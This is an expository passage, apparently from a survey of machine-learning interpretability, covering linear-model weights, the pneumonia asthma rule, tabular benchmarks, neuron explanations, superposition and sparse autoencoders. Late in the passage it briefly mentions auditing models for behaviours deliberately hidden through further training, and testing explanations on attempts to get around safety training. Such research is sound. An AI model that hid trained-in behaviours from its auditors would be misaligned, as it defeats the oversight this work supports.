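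Even when the data determine the weights exactly, a large weight can belong to a variable that carries no information about the thing the model predicts. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor on the scalp records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat:

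x1 = signal + heartbeat, x2 = heartbeat.

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract x2 from x1, so the correct weights are (1, −1). If the signal is 5 and the heartbeat is 3, the sensors read x1 = 8 and x2 = 3, and the difference is 5. The two weights are equal in size, even though x2 has nothing to do with the signal. Statisticians call a variable like x2 a suppressor, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another variable.

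A suppressor can also have a positive weight. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the first channel separates two mental states fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label. The second channel is useless on its own, with a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output reaches a correlation of 0.92. The noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions, so adding the channels cancels much of it.

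The consequences could be serious if a surgeon used such weights to decide which tissue to spare. Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear models. For a single output, it amounts to computing the covariance between each input variable and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to x2, so x2 gets zero. Brain researchers still use the correction. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a model that predicts scores from the connections between brain regions.

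The weights are still useful alongside the corrected numbers. If a third sensor also picked up the signal but the model ignored it, its weight would be zero and its covariance well above zero. An engineer deciding which sensors a device can do without needs the weights, while a neuroscientist looking for the source of the signal needs the covariances.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a displayed model exposing a dangerous pattern comes from an American research project of the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than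 to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

A less accurate system that learned rules produced the unexpected rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the doctors told the team that the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma such a serious risk that most of these patients probably went straight to a hospital bed, or even to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) gives a second reason, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

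So the rule correctly described what had happened to past patients. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept earlier asthma patients alive.

Once the team could see the pattern, it was easy to fix. In the rule-based system, they could delete the rule. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and they could change its asthma weight from negative to zero or positive. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained twenty years later learned it too, and a doctor can flatten or redraw that model's asthma graph. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the new value, because the data contain too few untreated people with asthma to determine it.

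The neural network had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The team could have fixed this, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma variable or the patients who had asthma. They decided not to use the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get more aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The team instead used readable models such as logistic regression, although these were somewhat less accurate.

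This worry seems to have been justified. The graphs of the 2015 model also show lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, but confirming it takes people who know how hospitals treat patients, because the graphs alone can't.

Deleting a term has limits as well. The pneumonia data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are related to asthma. If the team retrained the model without the asthma variable, those terms could take over part of its effect. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained an additive model on survey answers to identify Americans who had already had a heart attack. At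 one fixed cut-off, it found 89.0% of the men but only 75.4% of the women.

Flattening every term that involves sex cut the gap, averaged over repeated runs, from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3. The rest presumably remained because other answers differ between men and women. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues also gave each sex its own baseline, the gap fell to 1.0. Using a different cut-off for each sex did about as well and also works for opaque models. Editing the curves has the advantage of leaving a record of what changed.

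### Facts about the model and facts about the world

The asthma pattern accurately describes the model and the hospital's records, but it gives the wrong answer about what would happen to a person with asthma who stayed at home. In his 2022 slides, Caruana calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial purposes, because an insurer wants to predict deaths under the care that patients receive. But the model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose that care.

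Readable models make it easier to mistake correlations for causes, since a graph of risk against age looks like a medical finding. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as causes. The curve for a blood test called BUN shows lower risk for patients who never had the test. Doctors tend not to order it for patients who look healthy, so the lower risk doesn't mean that skipping the test protects anyone.

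The heart attack survey contains an even clearer example. Earlier studies of the survey reported AUCs near 0.89, with inputs that included a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. People often get both because of a heart attack, so these variables are partly consequences of what the model is supposed to detect. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed them, the AUCs of all ten of their models fell to about 0.84. A reader of the original coefficients would have seen, correctly, that the models relied on chest scans, but would have needed to know when people get chest scans to realise that this made the models much less useful for screening.

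*Methods Overview* states that reading a model in place of the data requires assuming that the model's structure reflects the world. A linear model has a single coefficient for age even if the true effect reverses at 60. If another model predicts better, anyone who draws conclusions from the readable one has to explain why it should be the better guide to reality.

### Many models that fit equally well

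Decision trees are known for changing when the data change slightly. The usual training method starts with the question that best separates the training cases, splits the cases by their answers, and repeats the process in each group. Suppose that among 100 past loans, a question about income sorts 80 correctly into repaid and unpaid, and a question about length of employment sorts 79. Income becomes the first question. If the bank adds two loans that only the employment question sorts correctly, that question now gets 81 right to income's 80 and becomes the first question instead. The resulting groups contain different borrowers, so every later question can change too. The new tree may be about as accurate as the old one, but someone comparing the two would think the bank had changed its policy.

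This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform about equally well but lead to different explanations. The name comes from a 1950 Japanese film that presents four incompatible versions of the same murder. The models with weights (3, −1) and (1, 1) are an extreme case because they make the same predictions on all the data. More often, equally accurate models make different mistakes. If two loan models each misclassify 200 of 1,000 applicants, they can disagree on up to 400, and an applicant's chance of a loan may depend on which model the bank happened to choose.

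The ten models that Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained had AUCs within 0.0045 of one another. The predictions of the boosted-tree and random-forest models had a correlation of 0.986 or more with those of the additive model. For two large pretrained networks, the correlation was only 0.83. Some of that difference may come from the training procedure, which inflated the probabilities of the other models, but the networks may also really disagree with the additive model about individuals.

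Despite the Rashomon effect, a display is just as accurate a description of the particular model it shows. If a bank uses one model, that model's coefficients are the right ones to show a refused applicant. The effect is a problem for a scientist who wants to learn what causes default, because the data support several accounts and training picked one, perhaps by a tiny margin. It can help designers, because one of the equally accurate models may be readable.

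### Models too large to read

Caruana and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 input variables and 4,456 terms, so they sorted the terms by their contribution to a single patient's prediction and showed the top six instead of the whole model.

For one patient the predicted probability was 93%, against an average of 9%. The four largest terms were the patient's number of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months, and each added between 0.21 and 0.31 to the log-odds. These counts overlap and are correlated, so the model's division of credit among them is partly arbitrary. Their sum, 1.11, which triples the odds, is more meaningful than any one of them. The six listed terms add up to about 1.5, but going from 9% to 93% requires an increase of about 5. The other 70% comes from the remaining terms, most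 of them individually small. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain the prediction.

Trees grow even faster. A tree with up to 6 questions per case can have 64 leaves, and one with up to 12 can have 4,096. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limited its trees to six levels for this reason. The study also tested a method that searches for the best small tree instead of choosing one question at a time. It produced much smaller trees with nearly the same accuracy, but training took about a hundred times as long.

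Most practitioners combine many trees to make more accurate predictions. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that these ensembles work in much the same way as a single tree, although people consider them less interpretable. Each case still follows a path through every tree, so to understand a prediction from 500 trees, a reader would have to follow 500 paths and work out how hundreds of overlapping cut-offs combine.

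The exception is an ensemble in which every tree tests only one condition. Each tree then involves a single variable, so all the trees about age can be added together into one curve. For example, three trees that add 0.1 to the log-odds above the age of 50, 0.2 above 66 and 0.3 above 80 give a curve that rises from 0 to 0.1 at 50, to 0.3 at 66 and to 0.6 at 80. The ensemble is the sum of such curves, which makes it an additive model. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used kind of additive model, gets its curves from boosted trees in this way, which is why they can have sharp jumps.

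### How accurate readable models are

The most useful comparison of readable and opaque models on tables of data is TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets that its maintainers selected from 1,053 candidates. It rates models with Elo scores, as in chess, and gives a random forest with default settings 1,000 points. A model 400 points ahead of another should beat it on about ten datasets for each one it loses. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published the full leaderboard in their paper *TabAbax* at the end of October 2026. The leaderboard also shows how much of a model's error, on average, would be removed by switching to the best model for each dataset.

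| Model | Elo, predicting numbers | Removable error | Elo, predicting classes | Removable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 397 | 39% | 1,027 | 33% |
| EBM | 1,105 | 17% | 1,268 | 23% |
| Random forest | 1,130 | 16% | 1,151 | 26% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,451 | 11% | 1,375 | 20% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 2,395 | 1% | 1,920 | 6% |

The first four rows are for single models with tuned settings. Kumo-Tabular, which led the leaderboard with its default settings, is a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network trained in advance on many other tables. It takes the known cases of a new table as input and predicts the rest without further training.

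The readable EBM performs about as well as a random forest on regression and better on classification. Boosted trees beat the EBM more often than not, but on classification the difference in removable error is only three percentage points. The foundation models perform far better than all of these. Linear models do very badly on regression, although the benchmark has only 13 regression datasets.

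The large gap at the top is recent. In the June 2025 leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025), a tuned combination of LightGBM models scored 1,532, close behind a tuned neural network at 1,569. By October 2026, foundation models held all top ten places, and the leader was almost 550 points ahead of the same LightGBM combination. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) had reported first place for a version that does extra computation for each task. The common advice that boosted trees beat neural networks on tables, which *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* still gave in June 2026, no longer holds on this benchmark. Rudin's claim that readable models give up no accuracy no longer holds there either, at least as a general rule.

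TabArena's leaderboard doesn't include single trees or rule lists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable models with one another on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, EBMs came first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Single trees did worse, and straight-line models were near the bottom. For predicting one of two classes, EBMs had a slight lead, but the ranking of most other methods changed from dataset to dataset, and no measured property of the data predicted which would do best.

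An average over benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about any particular problem. After removing the two misleading variables from the survey of 442,067 Americans, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the best model, a foundation model called TabICL, had an AUC of 0.8440. The EBM reached 0.8430 and plain logistic regression 0.8405. Survey answers are coarse, and there may have been little left for a more flexible model to find. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

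## Neurons and image filters

Each regression coefficient belongs to a named input variable, such as age or floor area. In a neural network, only the first layer works directly on the input, so only its weights can be labeled this way. Deeper neurons combine the activations of other neurons, which still have no names after training.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) still gives a reason to hope that single neurons mean something. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer, so a neuron might serve as a meaningful input variable for the layers above it. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers visualize its weights, collect the inputs that activate it most, generate an input that activates it even more, or have a language model describe it.

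### Drawing the first layer

A first-layer neuron in a typical image network takes its inputs from a small patch of the image, with one weight for each pixel value. The network applies the same weights to patches all over the image. Researchers call such a set of weights a filter.

Suppose a filter covers a three-by-three patch of greyscale pixels, and its weights in every row are −1, 0 and 1. If each row of the patch goes from dark (0) through grey (0.5) to bright (1), each row contributes 1 and the total is 3. An evenly grey patch gives 0. The reversed patch, with the bright side on the left, gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

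Each weight belongs to one pixel, so you can draw the filter as a picture, with bright pixels for positive weights and dark ones for negative. This filter looks like a dark stripe next to a bright one. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. Most of the filters look like stripes at various angles or blobs of contrasting colours.

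These pictures are as faithful as a printed list of coefficients, but only first-layer filters can be shown this way. A second-layer filter in AlexNet has weights for 48 first-layer filters instead of three colours, and there is no natural way to show 48 values in one pixel.

### The inputs that activate a neuron most

Researchers can study a neuron at any depth by running the network on a large collection of images or texts, recording the neuron's activation for each one, and displaying the inputs that activate it most. For text, they usually colour each token by its activation. The method requires no assumptions about the network, and the examples are real inputs.

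The examples often fit several descriptions. If a neuron's top nine images all show dogs in snow, it might respond to dogs, to snow, or to dark shapes on a white background. Researchers would have to test other images, such as a dog on grass, to find out which. The top nine images out of a million also show little about how the neuron usually behaves, because it may respond weakly to thousands of other things.

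Explanations of neurons can also change with the dataset, as they did in earlier work that Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron that seems to respond only to ships may also respond to Korean verbs, but nobody will notice if the dataset contains no Korean.

### Generating an image

Feature visualisation creates an input instead of searching for one. It looks for the image x that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

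a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural properties such as sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the software calculates how the quantity would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the quantity. It usually repeats this hundreds of times.

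The image that most activates a first-layer filter can be predicted from the filter's weights. The activation before ReLU is w·x, the sum of the pixels multiplied by their weights. Among images with the same sum of squared pixel values, w·x is largest when x is a positive multiple of w, so the best image is a picture of the filter itself. Feature visualisation in effect extends these pictures to neurons in later layers, whose weights can't be drawn as images.

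Without the penalty, the search tends to find patterns like television static, which activate the neuron strongly but contain nothing recognizable. Researchers also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes remain.

Even then, the image that activates a neuron most strongly can differ from everything that activates it in practice. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that one neuron can detect unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who helped make the example famous in a 2020 paper, now thinks this was a mistake. He re-examined the neuron in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

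高 (2026), a journalist at the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains the new reading in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The training photographs include many cats and dogs, so images generated to maximize the neuron's value tend to include whiskers and fur that aren't needed to activate it. Cammarata's team kept the search for such images close to the activations that real photographs produce, and generated other images to minimize the neuron's value. On this evidence, the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the noses of cars and the jets from a fireboat raise its value, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

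### Descriptions written by a language model

Looking at pictures or texts one neuron at a time is slow, and a large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. In 2023 OpenAI published a way to automate the work, in a project that Cammarata had started:

1. A language model receives several texts, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
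2. A model that has only the description guesses the neuron's activation for each token of another text.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "the old ship sank" are 0, 0, 8 and 0. Given the description "words for boats", the model might predict 0, 2, 6 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.94 with the actual activations. Given "words for age", it might predict 0, 6, 2 and 0, which have a correlation of zero.

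Researchers later used a language model to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. On a sample that people had also described by hand, the automated descriptions averaged a quality score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human ones. The low human score suggests that the neurons or the scoring method limited the results, not just the language model's writing.

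### What a neuron in a current language model does

Neurons in the original transformer have one set of incoming weights, but most current language models use a more complicated kind with two, g and u:

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the vector from the residual stream at one text position, after a rescaling step. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so g·x works like a gate. If g·x is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when u·x is 2 and about −7.9 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is close to zero in both cases.

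The model then multiplies the activation by a third set of weights, w, and adds the result, a·w, to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the three sets has 4,096 numbers, so one neuron has 12,288 weights. Only a depends on the text, so the neuron always adds a multiple of w, which can be positive or negative. Because positive and negative activations have opposite effects, researchers often study them separately as the neuron's two poles.

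What makes a neuron fire (have an activation far from zero) can be quite different from what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap, of the AI company Anthropic, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have nothing obvious in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. The tool is called John the Ripper, and tradition attributes the Gospel to John. The activation is negative both times, so the neuron adds a multiple of −w.

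An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who judged the neuron by its top texts would probably call it polysemantic, but the Jacobian lens, a method for translating a vector inside the model into words, shows that it does the same thing both times.

A developer who wants to flag texts about hacking needs a description of what makes a neuron fire, but a researcher who wants to know why the model answered "John" needs one of what the neuron added to the output.

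### Why researchers turned away from neurons

For several years, most researchers considered neurons a poor unit of study. In a small language model that Anthropic examined in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers rated how well they could interpret the model's neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, OpenAI's automated project found only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable either.

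The main explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons but has to keep track of cats, cars and ships. It can give each of the three a direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), ship = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by that feature's numbers, adds the results and applies ReLU. If the image shows only a cat, the activations are 1 and 0. The check for a cat gives 1, and the checks for a car and a ship give −0.5, which ReLU changes to 0. Two neurons can therefore store three features without error, as long as only one occurs at a time. If a car and a ship appear together, the activations are −1 and 0, and the checks for a car and a ship each give only 0.5. If all three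 appear, their numbers cancel out, so both activations are 0 and the network detects nothing.

The first of these neurons responds to cats in one direction and to cars and ships in the other, although the three are unrelated. Larger networks have much more room for this arrangement. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap does little harm when each feature is rare, because features that interfere with each other seldom occur together. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that small networks trained on artificial data learn such arrangements.

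If large models worked like this, which features share a neuron would be close to arbitrary, and reading neurons one by one would be hopeless. Many researchers therefore began training a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

But a neuron that responds to unrelated things isn't proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. For example, a network with two neurons might store only two features, cat = (0.71, 0.71) and car = (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Both neurons still respond to both cats and cars, because neither feature lines up with a single neuron.

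*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components captured the network's behaviour more completely and were easier to understand.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Cammarata's essay argues that most researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. The essay presents its conclusions as a working hypothesis.

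The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose descriptions passed an automated test, while the 90% depends on a judgement about what counts as one job. The models and tools also changed.

Cammarata proposes that most neurons that seem polysemantic began with one pattern and branched out from it during training, and calls this "recursive generalization". One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 describes an imagined neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

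A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a plausible story about why a trained neuron responds as it does is weak evidence. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, because if the story is true, the links should appear one after another. Cammarata reports seeing this even in the least legible neurons of a retrained InceptionV1. But a neuron with a reasonable history can still be awkward to use. An alarm based on the "diy" neuron, for example, would go off for several different things.

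In a second test, according to 高, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle. This result counts against superposition, the idea that networks combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons. But it comes from only one fairly early layer of an image network, where the original neurons were already easier to interpret than those in later layers.

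Cammarata blames the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 on its design. With newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. 高's headline applies the 99% to AI in general, but the figure describes the last layer of an image model. An older design could also explain the poor results for AlexNet, which predates InceptionV1.

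*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical paper, followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Cammarata is a co-author, and the paper also comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that people can understand models from the inside.

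For each token, Tigges and colleagues first set all but the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter this little, a useful description of a neuron only has to cover the cases where it fires strongly.

They then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped its strong firings by the role they played. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare role related to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

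Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and other models tried to use them:

- **Detection.** From the description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations that a model had guessed from the description. For strong firings, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could possibly repair.
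- **Synthesis.** Agents wrote new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest of the three. For example, one neuron fires on the percent sign in discussions of "the 1%" who hold much of a country's wealth. Random passages rarely mention wealth, so a vague description such as "inequality" would pass. Passages about a 1% interest rate would be a harder test. The simulation result is stronger evidence because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use.

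Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research organisation Transluce, reached similar conclusions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which compares neurons with sparse autoencoder features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing the right verb form, as in "The parents are". They scored every neuron for its influence on the choice, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to nearly reproduce the full model's preference between "is" and "are", similar to the number of autoencoder features needed.

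Earlier studies had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output, the vector the model gets by multiplying every activation by its w and adding up the results. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves and needed about a hundredth as many units.

Shone and Dunlap looked at contributions instead of causes. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron that promotes unrelated concepts at different times, for example through its opposite poles, would pass Shone and Dunlap's test but might fail Cammarata's.

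In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), written a few days later, Linda Linsefors takes a position between the two camps and expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. The stream also needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write into the same 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, people can read neurons directly but still need other methods for the stream.

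### How many neurons a prediction needs

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model. In late November the group inneratom-ai (2026) published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which repeats the experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rises steeply. The same happens in the three other families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

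| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues reported. That count is for a narrow task, choosing between "is" and "are" in short, similar sentences, with the other neurons held at their average level. The larger counts are for predicting ordinary text almost as well as the full model does, with all the other neurons set to zero.

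The results of inneratom-ai are also compatible with the claim that each neuron has one main job. A model could have 286,000 active neurons, each with a perfectly clear label, but nobody could read that many labels for every token. So a large model's predictions could still be hard to follow even if each neuron had one main job.

The share that Tigges and colleagues reported also depends on which neurons one includes and how one ranks them. Their model has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left out its neurons. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share to 12%.

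The router may make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's sorting. The group hasn't repeated this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

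### Thresholds and unusual texts

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure changes with the threshold for counting weak activations. One neuron in the essay fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Lowering the threshold changes it from a Titanic neuron to one that covers a whole era. Someone also has to decide whether the weak and strong responses serve the same function. When only strong activations counted, about 97% of the neurons in the groups that Cammarata studied more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

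Nobody seems to have tested the 90% independently so far. inneratom-ai has announced a study in which it will label neurons to check it.

The texts used to test a neuron's description matter as much as the threshold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves in ways nobody expected. A description may work well on ordinary web text but fail on the inputs that cause trouble. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, tokens that make models malfunction, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and sequences with a new pattern that the model has to work out from context. It also proposes that we should learn more about what the model will do from any explanation than from reading the prompt.

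### From a named neuron to an explained behaviour

Knowing what a neuron contributes doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. The "John" neuron makes "John" more likely, but its label doesn't explain how the model connected the fourth Gospel with that name. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so it may be possible to follow how a model reaches an answer, but this would involve reading many neurons.

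Adding up the labels may not work either. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) trained a single vector that pushes a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Two other vectors each produced a different task, but their sum produced an unrelated third one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, and a neuron's output vector may behave more simply. But a neuron also adds the same w in varying amounts, together with the outputs of thousands of other neurons, so a label that is right for a moderate activation could be wrong for a very large one.

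Neurons can be useful without being fully explained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. They generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed the models' behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through further training.

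## Dictionaries of features learned by a second network

Even if neurons turn out to be readable, they would not explain the residual stream, whose individual entries have no reason to mean anything. The usual tool for reading the stream is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first two papers to apply the method to language models. Within about a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had built dictionaries with millions of features for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

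### Training a dictionary

Researchers first run the language model on a large collection of text and store the activation vector x at every position in one layer. The autoencoder then learns to turn each x into a longer list of numbers, f, and to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

rebuilt x = W_d f + b

The list f has one entry per feature. W_e holds the weights that detect each feature, and each column of W_d is the direction that a feature adds to the rebuilt vector. The vector b is a typical activation, which the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The numbers in c set how strong the evidence for a feature must be before its entry rises above zero. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

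(squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The second term is a penalty that keeps most entries at zero, and λ sets its strength. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features in which only 80 to 320 were active at a time.

In the network that stores three features in two neurons, the feature directions are cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87) and ship = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has learned exactly these directions, as the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d, and that b and c are zero. For a picture of a car, x is (−0.5, 0.87), so both neurons are active. Multiplying x by the three rows gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into f = (0, 1, 0). The only active entry is the one for car, and multiplying the car direction by 1 rebuilds x exactly.

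The penalty is necessary because x alone doesn't determine f. The three directions add up to zero, so f = (1, 2, 1) rebuilds the same vector as f = (0, 1, 0). The entries of (1, 2, 1) add up to 4 instead of 1, so its penalty is larger and training pushes f toward (0, 1, 0).

The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of every feature. If λ is 0.2, lowering the car entry from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.01 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.02. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, responds to problems with this penalty by proposing a variant that separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strong it is. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations,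 so some activations can use more features than others, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka autoencoders contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

### What a viewer sees

Training gives each feature only a number. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, and usually have a language model write a label, as they do for neurons. The best-known example is a feature in Anthropic's 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which activates most on texts that mention the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model started describing itself as the bridge.

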